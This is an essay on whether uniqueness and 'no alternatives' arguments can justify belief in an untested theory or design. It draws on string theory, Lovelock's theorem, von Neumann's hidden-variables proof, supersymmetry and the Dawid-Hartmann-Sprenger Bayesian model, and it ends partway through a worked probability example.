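# Whether Uniqueness Arguments Can Justify Belief Without Empirical Testing

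## What a uniqueness argument claims

A uniqueness argument is an argument for trusting a theory or design because it is the only one that meets certain requirements. People use such arguments mostly where tests are missing, either because nobody can run the experiment or because nobody wants to learn by trial whether a design fails. Philosophers of science have discussed them mainly in the context of fundamental physics, where they disagree about how much belief, if any, such arguments can support.

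The best-known example is string theory, which replaces point-like particles with tiny extended objects. Quantum theory and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, are hard to combine because calculations of how point particles interact through gravity produce infinities that physicists cannot remove. Strings interact over a small region instead of at a single point, which seems to solve the problem. No experiment has detected a string, and strings are probably far too small for any particle collider to reveal. A main reason many physicists trusted the theory anyway was that they knew no other way to bring gravity and the other forces under one quantum theory. In *String theory to the rescue*, the string theorist Joseph Polchinski (2015) conceded that the scales involved are incredibly small, but held that clues from known physics, together with string theory, gave reason to hope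 for unification.

Suppose an engineer choosing a control system for a chemical plant tells the owners that only one design can be safe. She has not run the design in the plant, because a failure could kill people. She bases her claim on ruling out the other designs. Some writers make the same kind of claim about AI architectures.

In both examples, the argument depends on what counts as a rival. The constraints are the theoretical or empirical requirements a rival must meet, and the candidate class is the set of theories or designs in which people look for one. Changing either can change the verdict. Richard Dawid, the philosopher who has done most to defend such reasoning, told the interviewer Richard Marshall that other approaches, such as loop quantum gravity, also try to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. String theory has no rivals only under the stricter requirement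 that one theory cover both gravity and the rest of particle physics.

### Proof and failed search

An engineer who says "only one design can be safe" could mean that she has proved that every other design in some class violates a safety requirement, or that her team spent ten years on other designs and none of them worked. These two arguments fail in different ways.

Physicists have recently made arguments of the first form about string theory. In *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) studied scattering amplitudes, the functions physicists use to calculate how likely colliding particles are to scatter in a given way. Their candidate class consists of amplitudes for four particles, in the simplest approximation, that respect basic principles such as special relativity and the rule that probabilities cannot be negative. They added two constraints. The first is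 that the amplitude must fall off faster than any power of the collision energy. The second, which they call their least conservative condition, is that the amplitude's residues, the polynomials that fix how strongly each intermediate particle contributes, must have no zeros beyond those that consistency forces on them. From these premises they derived only the amplitudes of string theory.

If a proof of this kind is correct, its conclusion does not depend on how long or how cleverly anyone searched for a rival. A doubter has to reject one of the constraints, name a candidate outside the class, or find a mistake. Some results in this literature are not finished proofs. *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (2026), for example, reports strong evidence for uniqueness "under the stated assumptions" but leaves part of the derivation as a conjecture.

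The second form relies on a failed search for alternatives rather than a theorem. Scientists have searched hard and for a long time for alternatives to a theory, and have found none that meets the constraints. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, gave this reasoning its usual name. They cautioned that the name describes the premise, that nobody has found a suitable alternative, and that the argument concludes only that the theory has become more probable, not that no alternative exists. A doubter can therefore accept every constraint and the whole history of the search, and still reply that the searchers were not good enough or that the problem was too hard for them.

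String theorists distinguish two ways of judging whether their theory is unique. *A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings* (2024) describes comparison with the known alternatives as the naive way, and a poor one, since there are so few alternatives to compare. It recommends deriving the theory's amplitudes from general assumptions instead. In *Uniqueness Criteria for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude*, Cheung, Hillman and Remmen (2024) likewise treated the old question of whether string theory is "the only game in town" as a hypothesis that can be investigated mathematically. Such work can settle a question about mathematical objects, but whether nature obeys the assumptions is a separate question.

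### Confirmation

A failed search can at best make a theory more probable, so the second form needs a theory of evidence that deals in probabilities. Dawid and his co-authors use the Bayesian one, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and prescribes how a person should revise them when new evidence comes in. Let T be the proposition that a theory's predictions are right, and let E be some piece of evidence. P(T) is the probability of T before the evidence, and P(T|E) is its probability given the evidence. E confirms T if and only if

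P(T|E) > P(T).

Suppose that someone gives the theory a 10 per cent chance, and thinks the evidence twice as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong:

P(T) = 0.10, P(E|T) = 0.80, P(E|not-T) = 0.40

P(T|E) = (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 0.18

Evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability by any amount, so a rise from 0.100 to 0.101 qualifies just as a rise to 0.99 does. A theory whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.18 is therefore confirmed but still probably wrong, and one that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 is disconfirmed even though it remains very likely.

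Some theoretical physicists objected to this usage. Physicists often say "confirmed" when they mean established beyond reasonable doubt, so they thought the phrase "non-empirical confirmation" made an untested theory sound as if it needed no more testing. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, replied that he had claimed nothing of the kind, and wrote that conclusive non-empirical confirmation has never occurred in any science. He also accepted that bare confirmation is too weak to be interesting. He wants to establish significant confirmation, by which he means evidence strong enough that even people who began with low expectations would assign the theory a substantial probability. Much of the dispute about uniqueness arguments is over whether they can provide significant confirmation or only bare confirmation.

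### Empirical and non-empirical evidence

Dawid and colleagues call evidence empirical for a theory when it falls within the theory's intended domain (broadly understood), stands in a logical or probabilistic relation to the theory, and has been observed. If string theory one day yielded a precise prediction for a particle experiment, data matching that prediction would be empirical evidence for the theory. In the engineer's case, a trial run of the controller would provide empirical evidence.

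Non-empirical confirmation is confirmation by evidence that lies outside a theory's intended domain and that no other scientific theory connects to that theory. Such evidence typically consists of facts about the research process. The label is a little misleading, because the evidence may still come from observation. For example, physicists searched for decades and found no rival to string theory, which is a fact one could check. But string theory is about strings and forces, and it makes no prediction about whether physicists will find competitors.

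When the evidence is empirical, we can calculate P(E|T) from the theory, which implies how likely the observation is. The theory doesn't imply how likely a search for rivals is to fail, so anyone who counts a failed search as evidence has to explain why 0.80 is a sensible number and why the corresponding figure for a wrong theory is lower. Dawid and his colleagues answer by introducing a third quantity, the number of rivals that exist. If there are few, a search is more likely to fail and the theory in hand is more likely to be right.

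Dawid excludes elegance, beauty and gut feeling as grounds for trusting a theory, because nobody has a clear measure of them and because an inference from a theory's beauty to its success relies on nothing outside the theory. The link between beauty and success therefore has to be assumed. A record of failed searches for alternatives at least describes something that happened, and those searches could have succeeded. If someone found a good alternative to string theory, the same reasoning would count against string theory.

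### Viability and scientific underdetermination

Dawid's more exact term for a "right" theory is "viable". A theory is viable within a stated range of tests if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect within that range. In particle physics, the range might be every experiment up to a certain energy. A theory can be viable up to that energy and fail above it, so a claim of viability is incomplete without the range. Dawid's paper with Hartmann and Sprenger uses a similar concept, empirical adequacy, which means consistency with past and future observations.

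Dawid has several reasons for avoiding the word "true". Physicists rely on theories that they do not believe to be strictly true. The standard model of particle physics, for example, is very successful, yet physicists expect a deeper theory that includes gravity to replace it. If someone therefore gives its truth a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability under Bayesian reasoning. Philosophers also disagree about whether success is a sign of truth, so they would keep assigning very different probabilities of truth to the same well-tested theory. This disagreement matters more here than in experimental work, where researchers can fix in advance how improbable a chance result must be before it counts as a discovery. A failed search for alternative theories has no such threshold, so its strength has to be measured by how much it changes the probabilities. Finally, an argument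 for truth might seem to support a theory that predicts nothing, whereas such a theory is trivially viable and non-empirical evidence cannot make it more so.

Anyone can turn one theory into infinitely many by adding variables that don't affect its predictions. If each version counted as a separate rival, the number of rivals would always be infinite. Dawid and colleagues therefore treat theories with identical predictions as one theory, and they do the same with theories that differ only in a detail such as the value of a parameter. Otherwise, they let scientists in each field decide what counts as a distinct theory.

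Scientific underdetermination, as Dawid uses the term, is the extent to which the available data fit different theories that future tests could tell apart. He claims that in some fields there are very few such theories. His concept is narrower than that of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that even all possible data might leave a choice between incompatible theories. In the Marshall interview, Dawid describes the extremes. If infinitely many theories fit the data and only one is viable, the chance of having picked the viable one is zero. If only one consistent theory is possible, the chance is 100 per cent, provided that a viable theory exists. Likewise, an engineer who rules out every design in a class but one can conclude that the remaining design is safe only if she knows that the class contains a safe design.

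Dawid also argues that everyone who trusts a tested theory already assumes limited underdetermination. If, for every possible result of the next experiment, some respectable theory fit today's data and predicted that result, nobody would have a reason to expect the result their own theory predicts. Scientists do rely on their theories' predictions, so they must believe that the number of serious rivals is small. This seems right as a description of scientific practice, but one cannot infer from it how small the number is in a field where the theory has passed no tests of its own.

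### From string theory to a general account

Dawid trained as a theoretical physicist and moved to philosophy because he was interested in the questions that string theory raised about knowledge. *Scientific Realism in the Age of String Theory*, an early paper, proposes a "principle of theoretical uniqueness", the principle that when a theory fully solves a hard problem of consistency, there tends to be no equally consistent alternative with different predictions. He did not yet separate proof that no alternative exists from failure to find one. He wrote that certain basic physical principles force anyone who wants a consistent theory to arrive at string theory, and he also appealed to the care with which physicists had looked for other options. He admitted that a different choice of principles might lead elsewhere, a doubt he thought nobody could entirely remove. Papers of 2006 and 2009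 developed what he called the argument of no choice. His 2013 book, *String Theory and the Scientific Method*, added two arguments, one from the past success of similar theories and one from a theory's explaining things it was not built to explain. The paper with Hartmann and Sprenger then put the argument from the failed search into Bayesian form. More recently he has used the term "meta-empirical assessment".

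### Working on a theory, believing it, acting on it

People who use a uniqueness argument to say that a theory deserves trust may be trying to justify working on the theory, believing it, or acting on it without testing it.

Working on a theory is the easiest thing to justify. Dawid lists several reasons to do so that have nothing to do with whether the theory is viable. A young physicist may choose the popular theory to get a job, or a neglected one in the hope of leading the field, and it can be sensible for a discipline to finish developing an existing idea before starting a tedious search for others. A lack of alternatives supports work on a theory even if it lends the theory no credibility, because there is nothing else to work on. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid reports that string theorists spoke with great confidence about their theory's prospects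 in the 1990s, but now often defend their work as worth pursuing and say less about whether the theory is likely to be correct.

He thinks this concedes too much. In his view, the strongest reason to spend a career on a theory is that it is probably viable, and in a field that seeks knowledge for its own sake, a well-founded probability is valuable even before any decisive test. For example, he considers it valuable to know that a comet impact very probably caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, even if nobody ever settles the question. The same could be true of string theory if the arguments for it are good enough.

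Acting on an untested theory or design is different again, because the consequences of being wrong matter. Suppose the engineer's reasoning justifies a probability of 0.9 that her controller is safe. That is more than enough to say that it is probably safe. But suppose also that, compared with leaving the plant shut, installing a safe controller would gain the owners 1 and installing an unsafe one would lose them 999. Installing it then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 999 = −99, and would be worthwhile only if the probability that it is safe were above 0.999.

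Dawid's own contrast between physics and medicine supports the same conclusion. He writes that researchers looking for a cure may assess an approach only to decide whether to pursue it, and that the eventual goal is a cure that is "sufficiently well tested to use". His defence of non-empirical confirmation concerns what physicists may believe while they wait for data, and it does not justify doctors skipping clinical trials.

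## What a uniqueness proof establishes and what it leaves open

A theorem about scattering amplitudes or controllers gives nobody a reason to trust a theory or a design until someone adds premises about the world. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The target meets the constraints C.
2. The target lies in the candidate class M.
3. In M, nothing except X meets C.
4. Therefore the target is X.

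In physics the target is the right theory of some domain. For the engineer at the chemical plant, it is a safe controller.

Mathematics can settle only premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the world, and premise 2 is easier to overlook because someone who reads only the conclusion may not notice that the mathematician had to choose a class before proving anything about its members. Stricter constraints or a narrower class make premise 3 easier to prove, but stricter constraints also make premise 1 harder to believe, and a narrower class makes premise 2 harder to believe.

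### Uniqueness without existence

Premise 3 means that at most one member of the class, X, meets the constraints. It would still be true if no member did, which is why mathematicians prove existence and uniqueness separately. The mathematician Oskar Perron invented a paradox to show what happens when they don't. *Perron's Paradox* (Pal, 2024) gives a version in which n is assumed to be the largest positive integer. Either n = 1 or n > 1. If n > 1, then n² > n, so n is not the largest. Hence n = 1.

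The only mistake in Perron's paradox is the assumption that a largest positive integer exists. Without it, the argument proves only that if there is a largest positive integer, it is 1, which is true but useless. Squaring any other positive integer gives a larger one, which rules it out. Squaring does not rule out 1, because 1² = 1, but 1 is not the largest integer, since 2 is larger. Futility Closet's *Perron's Paradox* (2009) quotes the mathematician Laurence Chisholm Young, who called the implications "devastating" because people have always begun algebra problems with "Let x be the desired quantity" and so assumed that this quantity exists.

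Physicists can often assume that a correct theory exists. Gravity behaves in some way, so presumably some theory describes it correctly, even if that theory lies outside every class they have studied. In engineering, there may be no safe design. "Only X could be safe" means that every other design is unsafe, but X may be unsafe too.

Suppose an engineer proves that any controller without an independent shutdown circuit can cause an explosion, and that only one of the available controllers has such a circuit. She has good reason to reject the others. But her proof shows only that the circuit is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient, so the remaining controller may still be unsafe if, for example, it has a faulty sensor. She could show directly that this controller is safe, but then she would not need the uniqueness argument.

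### How doubts about the premises add up

The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. By a basic rule of probability, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the probabilities that premises 1, 2 and 3 are false. Then

P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃).

The last term, d₃, includes the chance of a mistake in the proof. Someone who assigns the premises probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 has doubts of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02. These sum to 0.17, so her probability for the conclusion should be at least 0.83. If the premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84, which is only slightly higher.

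This is a lower limit. X may be right even if one of the premises is wrong, and good experimental evidence for X can justify more confidence than the argument alone. But the limit falls as the list of constraints grows. With ten constraints held at 0.97 each, it is 0.70 before any doubt about the class or the proof is counted, and it reaches zero once the doubts add up to 1. Checking the proof again doesn't help much, since complete certainty about the mathematics in the example would only raise the limit from 0.83 to 0.85.

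### General relativity and Lovelock's theorem

General relativity describes gravity by means of the metric, a quantity that fixes distances and durations throughout spacetime. Einstein's field equations relate the curvature of spacetime to the matter and energy in it. In the early 1970s the mathematician David Lovelock proved that, on certain assumptions, these are the only equations possible:

- Spacetime has four dimensions.
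- The gravitational side of the equations depends on the metric alone, with no further field, and only on its values and derivatives at the point in question.
- It contains no derivatives of the metric higher than the second.
- It is a symmetric tensor of rank two, the same kind of object as the one that describes matter, and it has zero divergence, as the conservation of energy and momentum requires.
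- The equations take the same form in all coordinate systems.

The result is

G_ab + Λg_ab = 8πG T_ab,

where G_ab describes curvature, g_ab is the metric, T_ab describes matter and energy, and G is Newton's constant. Λ is the cosmological constant, whose value the theorem leaves to measurement. The uniqueness is also a uniqueness of equations only. *Modified Gravity and Cosmology* (2011) points out that physicists can derive the same equations from more than one action, the quantity from which they usually start when they construct a theory.

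Physicists who want a different theory of gravity have to drop one of the assumptions of Lovelock's theorem, and they have tried dropping most of them. *Testing General Relativity with Present and Future Astrophysical Observations* (2015) uses the theorem to sort modified theories by the assumption each violates. Some add another field alongside the metric. Other options in *Post-Newtonian Gravity in Cosmology* (2017) include higher derivatives, extra dimensions, and laws that make gravity at one place depend directly on conditions elsewhere. *Modified theories of Gravity* (2022) explains that if spacetime has more than four dimensions, Lovelock's reasoning leads to general equations with additional terms, and Einstein's theory is a special case.

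The theorem gives general relativity as much support as the theorem's assumptions have, and some of those, such as the absence of any additional field, need to be tested by experiment. Conversely, if astronomers found that gravity departs from Einstein's equations, they would know that at least one of the assumptions is false.

### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics generally gives only probabilities for the result of a measurement. Hidden variables would be further facts about a system, missing from its quantum state, that settle each result in advance. In a book of 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that such facts could not underlie quantum mechanics as it stood. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out his four assumptions, which in simplified form are:

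- Every physical quantity has an average value over a large collection of systems, and a quantity that cannot be negative has an average that is not negative.
- Averages add. The average of R + S equals the average of R plus the average of S, even if nobody can measure R and S together.
- Each physical quantity corresponds to exactly one operator, the mathematical object that represents it in quantum mechanics, and a function of the quantity corresponds to the same function of the operator.
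- The sum of two quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

From these he derived the standard quantum formula for averages and showed that no collection of systems that obeys it can have a definite value for every quantity. *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub, 2010) repeats a simple example from the physicist John Bell. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along the x direction gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along the y direction. The quantity whose operator is the sum of those two operators takes the values +√2 or −√2. If hidden variables fix all three values, each average is just the value itself, so √2 or −√2 would have to equal the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1, which can only be −2, 0 or 2.

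Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, found the weak premise in 1935, and Bell found it again in 1966 without knowing of her work. Averages add in every ordinary quantum state, but a hidden-variable theory treats a quantum state as a mixture of hidden states and has to reproduce the averages only for the mixture. The values don't have to add within each hidden state.

To see how this can work, take a quantum state in which the x-spin is always +1 and the y-spin averages 0, so that the sum quantity averages 1. Let the hidden states all have x-spin +1, half of them y-spin +1 and half −1. Let the sum quantity be +√2 in 85.4 per cent of them and −√2 in the rest. Its average is then

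0.854 × 1.414 − 0.146 × 1.414 ≈ 1,

as it should be. The values fail to add in every single hidden state, and the averages come out right.

Hermann also argued more generally, in a passage that Mermin and Schack reprint, that the success of the quantum formalism so far does not show that undiscovered laws have the same mathematical structure. Her point applies to any uniqueness argument whose constraints come from current theory, since accepting premise 1 then means assuming that the next theory will satisfy them.

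In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics. Eleven years later, Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron still described von Neumann's proof as an early and "rather decisive answer" to the question of whether hidden variables are possible. Historians and philosophers disagree about whether von Neumann made a mistake. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that he never claimed to exclude all hidden variables, only those that fit the operator structure of quantum mechanics. Bub reads the proof as excluding theories in which measurements reveal values that the quantities already had. Bohm's theory is not of that type. In his theory, a particle at rest in a closed box can turn out to have momentum when someone measures it, because the measurement changes the wave that guides the particle.

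Bub takes the second assumption to define the "sum" of two quantities that nobody can measure at once, so it cannot be false. Mermin and Schack reply that the fourth assumption already defines the sum, so the second is a substantive claim, which von Neumann had no reason to make about hidden states. Their argument seems stronger. Neither side disputes the theorem, but they disagree about which theories von Neumann meant to include in his candidate class. Anyone who concluded from his proof that no hidden variables of any kind were possible was relying on a class that left out Bohm's theory.

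Bell also repaired the proof. He required averages to add only for quantities that can be measured together, and still ruled out a large class of hidden-variable theories. He then questioned his own assumption that the result of a measurement does not depend on what else the experimenter measures with it.

### The Coleman-Mandula theorem and supersymmetry

Physicists distinguish external symmetries, which involve space and time, from internal ones, which do not. The laws of physics stay the same if one rotates a laboratory, for example, and the strong nuclear force stays nearly the same if one exchanges protons and neutrons. In the 1960s some physicists hoped to merge the two sorts in one larger symmetry. They wanted to explain why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass, and to place particles with different spins in a single family. After several partial results against the idea, Sidney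 Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that external and internal symmetries can be combined only trivially, side by side and independent of each other. The philosopher of physics Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, lists their five conditions, which are roughly these:

- The full set of symmetries includes those of special relativity.
- All particles have positive energy, and there are finitely many types below any given mass.
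- Scattering amplitudes are analytic, a strong form of smoothness, in the energy and in the momentum that the particles exchange.
- Any two particles scatter off each other at almost all energies.
- The operations that generate the symmetries have a certain mathematical form, in a condition that Coleman and Mandula themselves called "both technical and ugly".

Most work on merging the symmetries stopped, but within a few years three groups had merged them. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow were first, in 1971, followed by Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov and then by Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino. All three groups dropped an assumption that was not on the list. Coleman and Mandula had represented symmetries by Lie algebras, whose defining relations use commutators, expressions of the form AB − BA. The new theories also used anticommutators, AB + BA. Mathematicians had described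 algebras that use both, called graded Lie algebras, in the 1950s. The resulting symmetry, supersymmetry, connects particles of different spin.

None of the three groups was trying to get round the theorem, and Dardashti reports that their original papers did not refer to it. *Lie subalgebras of the Weyl algebra*, a later mathematical work, describes the restriction to the older kind of symmetry as "absolutely natural at that moment, in 1967". This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the bound on warrant, because a careful physicist in 1967 could have assigned a doubt to each of the five conditions, added them up, and left out the one assumption that mattered. She would in effect have given premise 2 a probability of 1 without realising it was a premise.

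Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius then proved that supersymmetry is the only additional symmetry possible once anticommutators are allowed. The lecture notes *Introduction to Supersymmetry* note that still weaker assumptions might permit others, though nobody had found a physically compelling example. The fact that supersymmetry avoids the first theorem's restrictions also does not show that nature is supersymmetric. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, found none of the predicted partner particles in its first decade.

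### Which assumption to give up

All three results are no-go theorems, or work like one. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as one showing that a set of assumptions is incompatible with certain predictions, so that at least one assumption must be given up. Dardashti emphasises that the theorem does not determine which. He divides its ingredients into the goal physicists want to reach, the physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that express them, the framework of the proof, and sometimes a piece of background physics that nobody wants to abandon. Physicists have tended to give up the goal, because it is the one ingredient they have not yet established. But physicists who differ in their confidence in the other ingredients can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same theorem.

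Dardashti thinks the mathematical structures deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Experiments can support a physical assumption such as the conservation of energy. They can also show that a given mathematical structure is inadequate, as happened with classical probability theory in quantum mechanics, but they leave untested many structures that are more general, and physicists can't check all of these without a complete list, which nobody has. He therefore recommends reading no-go theorems, at first, as "go theorems", which physicists can use to find where they might look for a way to reach the goal. Modern theorists of gravity use Lovelock's theorem this way.

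A uniqueness proof can become more convincing over time even if the mathematics doesn't change. If physicists explore the alternatives to one of its assumptions and keep finding new contradictions or absurd physical consequences, that assumption gains support, and the theorem becomes a better reason to think the goal it rules out is impossible.

### Poincaré's proof and elimination from measured facts

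A theorem supports its conclusion much better when one of its main premises is a measurement. The standard example concerns the radiation that a hot, perfectly absorbing body gives off. In 1900 the physicist Max Planck found a formula that fitted new measurements of how the energy of this radiation is spread over different frequencies. His derivation depended on letting an oscillator of frequency ν have only the energies

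0, hν, 2hν, 3hν, ...

where h is a constant. In classical physics an oscillator can have any energy in between.

Planck's derivation showed that discontinuous energies are sufficient to produce the observed spectrum, but not that they are necessary. A conservative physicist could still hope that a milder change to classical physics would also work. Paul Ehrenfest in 1911 and Henri Poincaré in 1912 ruled this out by deriving the discontinuity from the spectrum.

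In *Science and Certainty*, Norton (1994) reconstructs Poincaré and Ehrenfest's argument. Apart from some uncontroversial auxiliary assumptions, its general premises are that the radiation belongs to a system with very many parts, that these parts exchange energy and have reached equilibrium, and that the system as a whole behaves in the way that is most probable given its parts. These premises leave open whether energy is continuous. Combined with Planck's formula, which comes from measurement, they entail exactly Planck's series of energies. Since other formulas also fitted the data, Poincaré and Ehrenfest gave a second version that replaces Planck's formula with the weaker assumption that the total energy of the radiation is finite. This version still entails a discontinuity at zero energy. Ehrenfest also showed that the closer the true formula is to Planck's, the closer the discontinuity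 must be to the one in Planck's theory.

Norton describes two main ways doubters could resist the conclusion. The first was to deny that the radiation was a statistical system, but Einstein had shown in 1909 that a non-statistical system and an ordinary gas would together violate the second law of thermodynamics if they interacted. The second was to deny that the radiation was in equilibrium. James Jeans tried this, but he could not find a classical account that fitted both the spectrum and the known behaviour of electric charges, and he became a leading advocate of the quantum theory.

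Norton calls this form of reasoning eliminative induction and compares it to a detective ruling out suspects one by one. He thinks its great advantage is that it moves the risk into a premise that people can examine. Someone who has seen many black ravens and infers that all ravens are black relies on a general rule about inferring from samples, and it is hard to say how reliable that rule is. If she adds the premise that, for biological reasons, all ravens must have the same colour, her conclusion follows by logic. The risk is now in the added premise, which a biologist can investigate. Norton accepts that support for such premises must itself come from ordinary, fallible induction. He says the best arguments start from a very large range of possibilities and correspondingly weak general premises, which means that d₂ in the bound is small.

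*Classical physics and early quantum theory* (1997) disputes Norton's use of Poincaré's proof and maintains that the evidence left a real choice between the two theories. In *Newtonian gravity, quantum discontinuity and the determination of theory by evidence*, Bonk (1997) argues that it is a mistake to treat such deductions as inductive support for their conclusions. This objection seems right to the extent that a deduction cannot create support that its premises lack. But it can pass on the support they have, and here the premises were a measured spectrum and a very general form of statistical mechanics. The conclusion was also modest, since Ehrenfest and Poincaré argued that energy must be discontinuous but left it to others to find a complete theory in which it is.

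Norton's confidence and Dardashti's caution are compatible, because the cases they describe differ in how thoroughly physicists had examined the premises. Before 1967, particle physicists had not investigated replacing Lie algebras with something more general. Jeans, by contrast, had worked on a way out of the argument for discontinuity and gave it up because he could not make it work.

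## How a failed search for rivals can support a theory

Jeans accepted the quantum theory after failing to find a workable classical account of radiation. He also had the argument of Poincaré and Ehrenfest to consider, but scientists often have only the failed search. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger give palaeontology and archaeology as examples. Those fields study events that left few traces, so a theory's standing depends heavily on whether anyone has found a convincing alternative. The three philosophers built a probabilistic model of the no alternatives argument to find out whether a failed search is ever a good reason to believe a theory. In the model, it raises the theory's probability if five assumptions hold.

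### Why the evidence bears on the theory only indirectly

Let T be the proposition that a theory is empirically adequate. Let F be the proposition that scientists have found no alternative to it despite a long and hard search. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data, and make its own predictions for some set of future experiments. Dawid and colleagues ask when P(T|F) > P(T).

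A failed search for rivals has no direct bearing on the theory, because the theory does not imply how likely such a search is to fail. A physicist also cannot argue that someone would have refuted the theory by now if it were wrong, because that argument works only if people have run tests that the theory could have failed.

She needs a third fact that affects both T and F. In *Assessing Scientific Theories*, Dardashti and Hartmann compare this to yellow fingers and heart disease. Yellow fingers don't cause heart disease, but they are evidence of it because smoking causes both. Once a doctor knows whether a patient smokes, the colour of the patient's fingers is no further evidence of heart disease.

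In the model, the number of rivals, Y, has the same role as smoking. Y includes rivals no one has thought of. When there are few rivals, a search is more likely to fail because there is less to find. The theory in hand is also more likely to be adequate, because scientists have no perfectly reliable way of picking the right theory from those that fit the data. Dawid and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which was fruitful but wrong, as an example of what scientists tend to produce when they enter a new field.

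A search can also fail because the problem is too hard or because, as Dawid puts it, scientists have not been diligent or clever enough. The model therefore has a fourth variable, D, for difficulty. D covers everything that affects whether a search succeeds, except the number of rivals. This includes the scientists' ability and the mathematics, computers and experiments available to them.

The paper represents these relations in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Arrows run from Y to T, from Y to F, and from D to F. No arrow joins T and F, so F can provide evidence about T only through Y.

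### The five assumptions

Write k for a possible number of rivals and j for a level of difficulty, with higher j meaning a harder problem. Then let

yₖ = P(Y = k), the probability that there are exactly k rivals,

qⱼ = P(D = j), the probability that the problem has difficulty j,

tₖ = P(T | Y = k), the probability that the theory is adequate if there are k rivals,

fₖⱼ = P(F | Y = k, D = j), the probability that the search fails if there are k rivals and the difficulty is j.

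The assumptions are:

- **A1.** Someone who already knew the number of rivals would learn nothing more about the theory from the failure of the search. In symbols, P(T | F, Y = k) = P(T | Y = k).
- **A2.** The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals: P(Y = k, D = j) = yₖqⱼ.
- **A3.** At any given difficulty, more rivals never make a failed search more likely, and for any given number of rivals, greater difficulty never makes it less likely. So if i < k, then fᵢⱼ ≥ fₖⱼ for every j, and if j < m, then fₖⱼ ≤ fₖₘ for every k.
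- **A4.** More rivals never make the theory more likely to be adequate. If i < k, then tᵢ ≥ tₖ.
- **A5.** For at least one pair of numbers i < k, both numbers have positive probability, tᵢ > tₖ, and fᵢⱼ > fₖⱼ for some difficulty j (which must itself have positive probability).

Dawid and colleagues regard A1 and A2 as the most important assumptions, and call them "eminently sensible". A1 could still fail in practice if physicists search less hard for rivals to a theory that they already have independent reasons to believe. The failure of a search would then be connected with the theory's merits in a way that doesn't depend on the number of rivals. The model deals with this only by defining F to include a long and energetic search.

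A3 and A4 are weak because they allow additional rivals to make no difference. A5 requires that the number of rivals make a difference in at least one case, and that the person using the argument be unsure of that number.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Under Theorem 1, if the number of rivals is finite and A1 to A5 hold, then P(T|F) > P(T), so a failed search confirms the theory.

The inequality holds exactly when the quantity Δ = P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) is positive. A1 and A2 allow us to write its parts as sums over the possible numbers of rivals and levels of difficulty:

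P(T) = Σ yₖtₖ

P(F) = Σ qⱼyᵢfᵢⱼ

P(T and F) = Σ qⱼyᵢtᵢfᵢⱼ

Substituting these into Δ, and collecting the terms that belong to each pair of numbers i and k, gives the last line of the proof:

Δ = ½ Σ qⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ) > 0,

where the sum runs over all levels j and all pairs with i ≠ k. Each pair occurs twice, once in each order, which is why there is a factor of one half.

If i is the smaller number in a pair, the first bracket is zero or positive by A4, and the second is zero or positive by A3. If i is the larger number, both brackets are zero or negative. The product is zero or positive in either case, so no term in the sum is negative. By A5, at least one term is positive, so the whole sum is positive.

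As the number of rivals to a theory grows, the theory is less likely to be adequate and a search for rivals is less likely to fail, so a failed search is evidence that the theory is adequate, and vice versa. The theorem that shows this is useful mainly because it identifies what a person has to believe to make the inference, so a critic can ask which of those beliefs that person has reason to hold.

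Hartmann (2016), in a talk that was also called *Assessing Scientific Theories*, gave a simpler version with the difficulty held fixed. He also stated the size of the effect, which is

P(T|F) − P(T) = Δ / P(F).

A failed search for rivals greatly raises a person's confidence in a theory only if that person is unsure how many rivals exist. The number of rivals must also substantially affect both how likely the theory is to be correct and how likely the search is to fail.

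### A worked example

Suppose a physicist thinks that her theory has either no rivals or exactly nine, and that the search for them is equally likely to have been easy or hard. She assigns these probabilities:

| | No rivals | Nine rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Theory is adequate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Easy search finds nothing | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hard search finds nothing | 1 | 0.9 |

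If there are nine rivals, the chance that the search misses all of them is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. If there are none, it is certain to find nothing. Hence

P(T) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

P(F) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

P(T and F) = 0.3 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.305

P(T|F) = 0.305 / 0.65 ≈ 0.47

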